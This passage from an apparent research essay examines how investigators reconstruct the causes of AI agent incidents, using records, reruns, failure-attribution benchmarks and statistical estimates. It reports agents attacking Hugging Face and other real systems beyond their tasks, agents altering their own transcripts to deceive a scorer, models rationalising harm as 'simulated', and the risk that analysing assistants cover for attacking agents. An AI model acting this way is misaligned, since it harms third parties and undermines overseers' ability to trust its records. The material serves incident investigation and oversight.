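This claim is false, and a reader can show that without new evidence. The scaffolding summarises the agent's context only when it has grown too long, so the context's length is another factor within the limits. The list also omits whatever broke the backup job. The job had worked ten days earlier, and the stopping rule requires the company to go back that far.

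New evidence could refute a corrected version of the claim. For instance, the setting's change history might show that the agent had switched databases itself. Finding that the model had learned in training to delete too readily would not refute the claim, because that tendency lies outside the boundary. Nor would finding out why the company moved its data, because that reason comes before the stopping point.

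When the agent's variability prevents the counterfactual test from giving a yes-or-no answer, the company could borrow the reviewers' factor of two and include anything whose removal would at least halve the chance of the loss. The disappearance of the three words would easily qualify if it made the deletion fifteen times as likely.

### What a relative claim leaves open

An investigator can make a claim of completeness easier to defend by narrowing the scope of the investigation. The terms of METR's investigation left out how the agents' message board began and how OpenAI responded. An account could be complete within those terms and still omit most of what OpenAI had to repair. Because METR published the terms, readers could at least see what was left out.

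Vague entries cause a different problem, because a company can reinterpret them after the fact. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents have not always overturned theories of safety, because people explain the accident in hindsight as fitting what they already believed. Similarly, a company that listed "inadequate safeguards" could say that this entry had covered each newly discovered factor all along. The level of detail therefore has to be fixed before critics start looking for missing factors.

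Investigators may also miss a cause because they lack the concept for it. Flight crews now receive Crew Resource Management training, which covers how they communicate and make decisions together. Before this training became widespread, according to *Causal Analysis*, investigators often learned little about how teamwork contributed to accidents. The training gave them terms for describing it. Without those terms, a boundary that included the whole crew would not have helped much, because investigators did not know what to look for in how its members worked together. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, estimate that investigation methods lag behind technology by 20 years or more. The sociologist John Downer argues that new technology makes some surprises unavoidable.

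A claim may also go unrefuted only because the evidence against it is gone. Without a log of the summarising, the company could have left the three lost words off its list, and its critics might never have proved the company wrong.

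## Whether the missing steps can still be recovered from records and reruns

Methods such as the sufficiency test, fault trees and CAST can point to a gap, but investigators still need evidence to find out what happened. Optimists point out that AI agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, and that investigators can run the same model again. Sceptics reply that the AI company usually chooses which records outsiders see, that agents may tamper with them, and that a rerun shows what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it did during the incident. Two investigations from the summer of 2026 are relevant here, one into the Hugging Face break-in and one by Anthropic into its own models.

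### How much of the record the investigators had

Wijk and colleagues measured their record coverage, the share of relevant activity that their data contained. On their first two visits to OpenAI, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. The investigators also had a copy of the agents' message board, which they could check against the transcripts.

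The investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the 285 transcripts found by a search based on the known steps held roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

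OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen by a simpler rule. The set included any ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the name of the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time an AI assistant found the exact action that had written 93 of them. It traced six more to an agent but not to an action, and one to nobody. (The detailed breakdown lists seven in the middle group, so its rows add up to 101.)

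Some of the untraced actions came after the agent's transcript broke off. Two others were missing from the transcript because of a container reset, which returns an agent's working environment to an earlier state and erases the recent part of its transcript. The same agent took both actions, and it noted in its reasoning that it could see messages it did not remember sending.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity that week, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of it.

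The investigators also corrected a mistake once they had nearly all the transcripts. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to the successor to the agent that had started the board, and this successor had sent other agents hundreds of assignments. An account based only on the first set could have left out this coordinator.

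### What a sample of 100 messages can show

Suppose that a share m of the messages came from agents missing from the data. The chance that 100 randomly chosen messages would all be traceable is then (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the largest missing share that the sample leaves plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If investigators trace all 100 messages, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the missing share is below about 3 per cent.

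The real result was slightly worse because one message was untraced, and the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 4.7 per cent. The best estimate of coverage is 99 per cent, but the sample alone only just supports a claim of more than 95 per cent. Seven exact actions were missing, so the limit for those is nearly 13 per cent. The investigators separately estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, which gives some support to their higher figure.

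Even 3 per cent can matter, because a single message, such as the one that shared the Hugging Face credentials, can be a causal step. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so 3 per cent would be about 1,900 messages.

These limits apply only to the main message board. The investigators sampled messages from it, and OpenAI's second search selected agents that had come across it, so both would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without encountering the board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, including in other parts of Artifactory, on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues thought this plausible but did not check it carefully.

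Using two different searches gives some protection. The two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 of the first 285 were not in the second set. Some of those may have come from agents that showed signs of the intrusion but never used the board.

The sample is also silent about other dates. It cannot show whether anything is missing from the story of May and June.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

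A transcript is good evidence partly because the agent normally has no control over it. Some agents in the Hugging Face case gained a little control. To deceive the scorer, they developed ways to make the transcript misrepresent what had happened, and shared these methods on the board. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total.

All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no sign that an agent had managed to change earlier entries. But their search missed at least one case they knew about from other evidence, and a thorough enough alteration might leave no trace.

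An investigator therefore has to corroborate any important entry that an agent had a motive and the means to change. The best check is a record the agent could not reach, such as Hugging Face's server logs or, for the deleted customer table, the storage provider's records. The message board is a weaker check because agents had administrator control of the system it ran on by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR's October 2026 post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* argues that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical.

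An accurate transcript can also lack information that a causal account needs. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which is enough to place an effect before its cause.

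### Anthropic's search for unnoticed incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents. In each, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of data, a task known as a capture-the-flag exercise. Claude had been told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

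The search had missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, and in them they found a fourth incident from January. In September Anthropic reported a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

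The search found all four known incidents. That is some evidence that it misses few, whereas its size is not, but four is a very small test. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Earlier searches had already found these four, so they may be easier to spot than any that remain. If Anthropic has kept its network logs, it could estimate the search's coverage by tracing a random sample of outside connections to their transcripts.

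### What reruns add

An AI model is usually still available after an incident, so investigators can restart it from a chosen point in the transcript with one factor changed. This lets them run the counterfactual test instead of imagining its result. A crashed aircraft cannot be flown again, so investigators of the Chicago DC-10 accident had to use a simulator.

Anthropic did this for three of its four incidents. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, as part of a plan to find the flag. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

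In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to Claude's mistaken belief that the real internet was part of the exercise. It considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". If that belief drove the attack, evidence against it should have made the attack less likely.

The reruns did not support this. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the systems were real. The model then wrote that the systems might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns, much the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of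 reruns.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in favour of carrying on, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed. The first account had missed this biased reading as an intermediate step, although the transcript was already available.

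Other reruns tested different factors:

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were allowed, just before the next action | The model stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with none without the reminder |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | The model acted on the real site in 67%, compared with 69% before |
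| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | The model acted on the real site in 23% |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with an invented one | The model never backed off, compared with 5.5% before |
| Internal research model | Offered a penalty-free way to end a broken task, just after its target shut down | The model ended the task every time |

The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that its assumption about permission mattered more than whether it thought the company was real. It had already written that the company was real, so further proof made little difference.

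The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic took this as a cautiously hopeful sign that more advanced models behave better. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

The last row of the table points to a standing condition missing from the July report, the lack of an accepted way to give up. The fourth incident supports this. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a configuration error made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's system.

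Reruns also have weaknesses. A model restarted halfway through still has its earlier actions in its context and may continue in the same way. In reruns of more than one turn, another Claude model invented the replies to the model's commands. Starting from scratch avoids the first problem, but the new environment has to be safe and therefore artificial. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, but in each of those cases it had concluded, this time correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

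Investigators can also interrupt a rerun to question the model, but the answers are unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note.

### A step that left no record

Reruns can sometimes provide evidence of a step that nobody recorded. In the case of the deleted customer table, no log shows whether the scaffolding dropped the words "test data only" when it summarised the agent's context. If the company kept the original conversation, an investigator could have the same scaffolding summarise it 100 times to see how often the words are lost.

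Suppose that the words disappear in 70 of the 100 summaries. Take the same deletion rates as before, 30 per cent without the words and 2 per cent with them. Since the agent did delete the table, the probability that the words had disappeared is:

(0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.02) ≈ 0.97

The investigator could report the lost words as a well-supported inference. If they disappeared in only 10 of the 100 summaries, the probability would be about 0.63, and the report should leave the question open. The calculation assumes that the investigator has the same versions of the model and scaffolding, and that nothing else, such as a second message to the agent, was different that day. As with every rerun, somebody has to think of the missing step before they can test it.

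### How many reruns it takes

An investigator needs only about 25 reruns of each version to tell a 2 per cent deletion rate from a 30 per cent one, but many more to detect a smaller difference.

Suppose that an agent deletes a live table in 2 per cent of runs without some factor and in 6 per cent with it. By the usual standards, an investigator accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of reruns needed for each version is roughly:

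n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.06:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016 ≈ 372

That makes about 750 reruns in all. With only 50 reruns without the factor and 50 with it, the investigator should expect one deletion in the first group and three in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. But if a report should include any factor whose removal would at least halve the chance of the loss, then a factor that triples the risk belongs in it.

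The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so 750 full repeats would take at least 7,500 hours of agent time. Restarting late in the transcript and running only a few turns, as Anthropic did, takes much less time, but it cannot test factors from earlier in the run.

The 3 per cent limit also applies to reruns without the suspected cause. If an agent deletes nothing in 100 of these reruns, it might still delete something nearly 3 per cent of the time.

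An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would be even harder. The 1,200 agents on the board influenced one another, so investigators could not treat each one as a separate trial. To test what would have happened without the board, they would have to repeat the whole episode many times.

### Access to the models and their training

Outsiders can run these experiments only if the developer lets them. In July 2026 METR proposed what independent investigators should have after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main requests:

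- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data, using AI classifiers, to see how often similar behaviour occurred in training
- for the most thorough investigations, ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

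METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

At OpenAI, the investigators received transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but they could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to research, including by its own staff. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented the best test of the agents' motives. An investigator could have given the model the same task, told it that nobody would check its transcript for the intended method, and seen whether it still looked for a way into Hugging Face. OpenAI could still allow this test if it has kept the encrypted copy.

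Anthropic investigated its models' training and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It was usually right that they were, because much of its training took place in simulations.

Anthropic found one probable contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one included a few early exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The company chose the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers it a mistake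 to have left out the early exercises.

The experiment is small, and the released version also had a change to its rewards, so the exercises may not explain the whole difference between the two original versions. Even so, the choice between versions is a causal factor that no transcript of the incident could contain. Outsiders would probably never have learned of it if Anthropic had not investigated its training and published the result.

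METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently. The initial eight-week agreement covers interviews with employees, who may share confidential information, and transcripts from outside the incident dates. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers had also received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents.

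### What companies have to report and keep

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires much less than METR asks for. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements without analysing the causes.

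The European Union asks for more under its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to meet this requirement. Companies that follow it report the chain of events that led to the incident and a root cause analysis, which covers the model outputs that contributed, the inputs behind them and any failures of safeguards. They also keep the documentation for at least five years.

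The Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, which applies once the duties for those systems take effect. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for reruns because a developer that quickly retrains or patches a model may no longer have the version that caused the harm.

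The OECD cannot impose duties on companies, and its 2025 common reporting framework is voluntary. The framework lists criteria for describing incidents consistently across countries, which makes it more useful for comparing incidents than for reconstructing one.

None of these rules would guarantee a record of the scaffolding's summary in the deleted-table case. A company can base its reported root cause analysis on whatever logs it has. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep three kinds of information for investigators: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. A log of every component's inputs and outputs would include the summary, and access to the system would allow reruns. Developers would have to start logging before an incident, because a rerun cannot recreate an unsaved conversation.

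### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to stage incidents whose causes are known. A developer could let an agent cause harm in a sealed environment, keep a full log, remove the entries for one step, and give investigators the rest of the log and access to the model. Repeating this with different steps would show how often investigators recover the missing step and how often they report a step that never happened.

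The Hugging Face case could also provide better evidence. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. If investigators drew a random sample of these and tried to trace each to a transcript, they could find out whether agents that never used the message board had taken part.

METR's report on the Anthropic incidents should also help, since Anthropic has already published two accounts of the first three. Any causal step METR adds will be one the company missed even though it had all the records and could run the models itself.

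## Whether investigators find the steps that the evidence contains

Anthropic had the transcripts of its models' break-ins from the start, but its first account left out the models' biased reading of the evidence. A complete record helps only if investigators notice the causal steps it contains. Optimists expect a good method, a second team or an AI assistant to catch what one investigator overlooks. Pessimists reply that people rarely notice what a list leaves out, and that AI assistants introduce their own errors.

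### The pruned fault tree

The best-known evidence about people comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper. The three psychologists showed people a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an outcome down into possible causes. The outcome was a car that would not start. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, describes the version of the experiment with experienced mechanics. The tree had seven main branches: a low battery, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism or mischief, and all other problems.

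One group of mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches, so they should have added all the cases from those branches to "all other problems". If the first group had put 40 cases in the three branches, for example, the second group's figure for other problems should have been 40 higher. The actual increase was only half of what it should have been, which would be 20 cases in this example. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

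The mechanics must have known the missing causes from their daily work, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the whole result. But their task was closer to judging how far to trust a finished incident report than to investigating an incident. Fischhoff and colleagues asked for estimates, and the mechanics might have done better if asked directly what was missing. The experiment also compared two groups of people, so it shows that their estimates were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth about real breakdowns.

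Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Causes left off the tree may be harder to bring to mind. If the boundaries between branches are unclear, people may count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. If the tree looks credible, they may assume that whoever drew it included everything important.

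All three could affect someone who reads the company's first report on the deleted customer table. The reader may not think of the backups. They may take "the agent ran a delete command" to cover whatever went wrong inside the agent, including the loss of the words "test data only". Or they may trust that the company mentioned everything that mattered.

### How far experts agree

If competent analysts study the same incident separately and list different factors, some of them have probably left something out. The two analyses of the Glenbrook rail collision were not independent, so they cannot show how often this happens.

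Research on teams of AI agents provides a cleaner comparison. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) describes a benchmark called MP-Bench, for which three experts each studied the same 289 failed runs. Their experience in AI ranged from five years to more than ten. Working separately, they judged whether each step had helped to cause the failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done instead. A long run took each expert about half an hour.

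Of all the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1 per cent had a mark from only one of them, 27.8 per cent from two and 16.2 per cent from all three. The average expert therefore marked about half of the steps on the combined list:

(1 × 0.561 + 2 × 0.278 + 3 × 0.162) / 3 ≈ 0.53

The experts judged every step, so an expert who left one unmarked may have considered it and decided it was harmless, rather than overlooked it. In one of the paper's examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code, so only the first sees the code as a mistake. An incident report would benefit from including both opinions, because readers can assess a factor, and reject it if they disagree, only if the report lists it.

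Experts agree more when they have to name a single step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had experts choose the component and the step most responsible for each of 220 failures. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would give. Before any discussion, the experts scored 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step. They may have had more information than the MP-Bench experts, and their question was narrower, so the scores don't show that one group was better.

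### How well AI models find the failing step

In failure attribution, the automated version of this task, an AI model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. The benchmark that started this work, Who&When, appeared in 2025. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), it contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled. The Magentic-One runs are several times longer.

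Experts labelled each run with its "decisive error". Let Δᵢ be 1 if correcting step i would have turned the failure into a success, and 0 if not. The decisive step is the earliest one that qualifies:

i* = min { i : Δᵢ = 1 }

This applies the counterfactual test to one step at a time. A model gets one mark for naming the right agent and another for naming the exact step.

Three papers from September and October 2026 report the strongest results. Liao and colleagues trace how information passes from step to step, narrow the run down to at most four suspect steps, and ask a language model whether repairing each would have prevented the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of which steps depended on which, then searches outwards from the step most likely to be at fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu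 and colleagues, 2026) asks five recent commercial models directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best model for each score.

| Approach | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | not reported | 24.1 | not reported | 53.2 |
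| Zheng and colleagues | 82.1 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 52.4 |

An earlier method, CHIEF, has a slightly better agent score on the short runs, at 68.8 per cent. The gaps between the leaders are small and partly due to chance. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for the long runs are all multiples of one twenty-eighth, which suggests that they tested only 28 long runs, in which case one more correct answer would add 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues also told their models the right answer to each task. This is an advantage on a benchmark, but it is fair for incidents because investigators usually know what should have happened.

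All of these scores are far above chance. But on long runs, which look more like real incidents, the best model named the wrong step about 60 per cent of the time, even though the transcript contained the right one. Stronger models have come out since, so the figures may be out of date.

In some of these failures, the model may have picked up information about the failing step without using it in its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations, to pick out the failing step. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, named the right step in at most 14 per cent of the short runs when prompted, whereas the probe found it in 48 per cent. They conclude that the model encodes information about the failure that doesn't reach its answer. However, only the probe was trained on labelled examples of failing steps, which may explain some of the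 gap. They tested this only on models of up to seven billion parameters, and much larger ones may differ.

### Why naming one step does not show completeness

In the deleted-table case, the delete command is the obvious candidate for the decisive step, because the company would still have its records if the agent had not sent it. The company's first report names that command, so it would get full marks on a benchmark like Who&When, even though it omits the lost words, the wrong setting and the failed backups. An analyst who listed all of those but put the lost words first might get no marks for the step.

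Liao and colleagues acknowledge that several steps in one run may meet the definition, but they count only the earliest. If no single correction would have rescued the run, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would have helped most. In one of their examples, three agents worked on a puzzle about a missing character in a computer program. One agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, another passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third made up a solution from them at step 12. The method correctly picks step 12 and treats the other two as contributing errors. An incident report would need all three, since the third agent might have had no need to make up a solution if the first had returned the full definitions.

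The choice of definition can also change which step is the right answer. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is the invention, because it is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues instead choose the checker's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. Both steps are causal factors, and each benchmark leaves one of them out.

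MP-Bench ranks the steps in each run by how many experts marked them, rather than treating one step as the right answer. It scores a model on how closely the model's ranking matches the experts', with 1 for a perfect match. On the long runs, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the short runs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking.

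This is nearer to what an incident report needs, but it still measures agreement with three experts. A step that only one expert marked counts for little, even if the failure could not have happened without it. If a model finds a cause that all three experts missed, its score won't rise and may fall, because the extra step pushes other steps down the model's ranking. Like the other benchmarks, MP-Bench also covers only what the agents did, so it can't test whether a model would find a cause such as an unread inbox.

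### What fuller transcripts add

The runs in Who&When record what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21 per cent of these runs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore records each agent's full input, the results of its tool calls and the design of the system. It also includes a working copy of the system for reruns.

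They gave these traces to an AI program that could look up whatever it needed and work gradually towards a conclusion. With everything available, it named the right component in 66 per cent of failures and the right step in 30 per cent. When they withheld the inputs, its accuracy on steps fell to 19 per cent. When they also withheld the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 17 per cent on steps and 54 per cent on components. When they gave it the full trace and also let it rerun the system from a suspected step, its accuracy on steps rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

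In this test, recording the inputs added about 11 percentage points and reruns added about three. A developer who can do only one of them should probably record the inputs. Even with the full trace and the means to rerun it, a program disagreed with the experts about the step in two-thirds of cases.

### Errors by AI assistants

Benchmarks measure whether a model overlooks the right step, but an AI analyst can also report steps that never happened. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula used Gemma 2, a small open model, to extract causes from about 10,000 Swiss hospital reports, and checked 100 of the results by hand. The model got the main cause right in 84 and the contributing factors right in 72. It got the contributing factors wrong in 17, and in nine it listed contributing factors although the report described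 none.

One report stated only that a patient had received the wrong painkiller and that staff were monitoring the patient. The model listed the lack of a double-checking system and inadequate monitoring as contributing factors. Both problems are common in hospitals, so such inventions are hard to spot. The model was small enough to run on a laptop, and current models should do better, but anyone searching for missing steps could still mistake a plausible guess for a finding.

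Wijk and colleagues ran into both problems with a much stronger model when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long. One assistant left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

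An early search for deception also missed the agents' tampering with their own transcripts. The investigators found the tampering in follow-up work and only then searched for it specifically. A search for a general category may therefore miss a specific behaviour within it, which limits how far an assistant can replace someone who has thought of the particular step.

The assistants tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The assistant that wrote this up did not make clear that the agent was being malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second assistant to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the message board,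 but that approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

The investigators may never have read some of the assistants' findings. The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight what mattered most. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to read much of the final results from three of them, which covered joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. Any causal step that appears only in the unread results is missing from the report, even though it is in the evidence and perhaps in an assistant's analysis.

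Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the assistants had deceived them. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and those agents had cooperated in activity that they recognised as outside their task. The investigators worried that reading about this cooperation might make an assistant more likely to cover for other agents. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Using an assistant from another developer would have reduced this risk but not removed it.

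The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors. But nobody could have read that much material in the six days they had at OpenAI, and without the assistants they would have left most of it unread.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

By comparing two independent searches, an investigator can estimate how many steps both missed. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

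Suppose that two teams investigate the same incident separately. One lists 12 causal factors, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, or 80 per cent. If it is equally good at finding all the other factors, its 12 are 80 per cent of the total, N:

N = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different factors, so the estimate implies that both missed one. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had shared seven factors instead of eight, the estimated total would have been about 17, with 15 found and two missed.

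The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a factor no more likely to be on the other. Investigators with the same training, manual or logs will tend to find the same factors and miss the same ones. Suppose the incident had five more factors that neither team could have found, because both worked from logs that did not record them. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 15, but the true total would be 20.

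The estimate can also be far too low when both teams could in principle find everything. Suppose that 12 of the 20 factors are obvious, so that each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, and the other eight are obscure, with a 10 per cent chance. On average:

- Each team finds 12 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 11.6 factors.
- Both teams find 12 × 0.9² + 8 × 0.1² = 9.8 of the same factors.
- The estimated total is 11.6² / 9.8 ≈ 13.7.

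The teams have found 13.4 different factors between them and missed between six and seven, but the estimate suggests that the search is almost finished. This error occurs even if the teams never speak to each other, because the same factors are hard for both to find.

The estimate from the two Glenbrook analyses is weak evidence that few factors were missed, because the second analyst had borrowed from the first. The analyses listed 19 and 27 factors, with 18 in common, which gives an estimated total of 28.5. The two analysts had found 28 between them. But the overlap used in that estimate reflects the borrowing as much as the number of factors there were to find.

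AI assistants make the problem worse if both teams use the same one. In the MP-Bench tests by In and colleagues, repeated answers from one model differed much less than answers from different models. Combining models from different developers also improved the results. On the long runs, three models answering once each scored up to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the best model answering three times. Two teams that want a useful estimate should therefore use assistants from different developers and, if possible, start from different records.

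Other mistakes push the estimate up. A factor that one team invented lengthens its list without adding to the overlap. If two of the first team's 12 factors never happened, the correct figures are 10 factors for each team and 8 in common, and the estimate falls from 15 to 12.5. The estimate also rises if the teams use different names for the same factor or different levels of detail, such as when one lists "signaller's mistake" and the other lists three separate steps. The teams should therefore check each factor and agree on names before they compare lists. If the estimate is still several factors higher than the number they have found, they have good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that they can stop.

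### An experiment with removed steps

Much of the evidence for the gap-finding methods comes from cases that their supporters chose, often when the answer was already known. A fairer test would use staged incidents, because the experimenters would know the full causal pathway. The staged tests described earlier remove entries from the log to see what investigators can reconstruct. This test would keep the evidence intact and remove steps from the written report.

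Researchers could give each team a report with some steps removed, the complete evidence and one method: the sufficiency test, backward search, CAST or a list of steps from past disasters. Another group would use no set method. The removed steps should include events, standing conditions and failures of oversight, since a method may find some kinds better than others. Some teams should receive a complete report without being told, because a method is of little use if it leads people to find a gap in every report.

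Each method would then get two scores, one for the share of the removed steps that its teams recovered and one for the share of their proposed steps that were real. A team that recovered four of five removed steps and also proposed two that never happened would score 80 per cent on the first and 67 per cent on the second. A staged incident may have causes that nobody planned, so before counting an unexpected proposal as false, the experimenters would have to rerun the incident without the proposed factor and see whether the outcome changed.

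The test would have to be fairly large. By the same standards as for reruns, telling a method that recovers half of the removed steps from one that recovers 70 per cent takes about 90 removed steps for each:

n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

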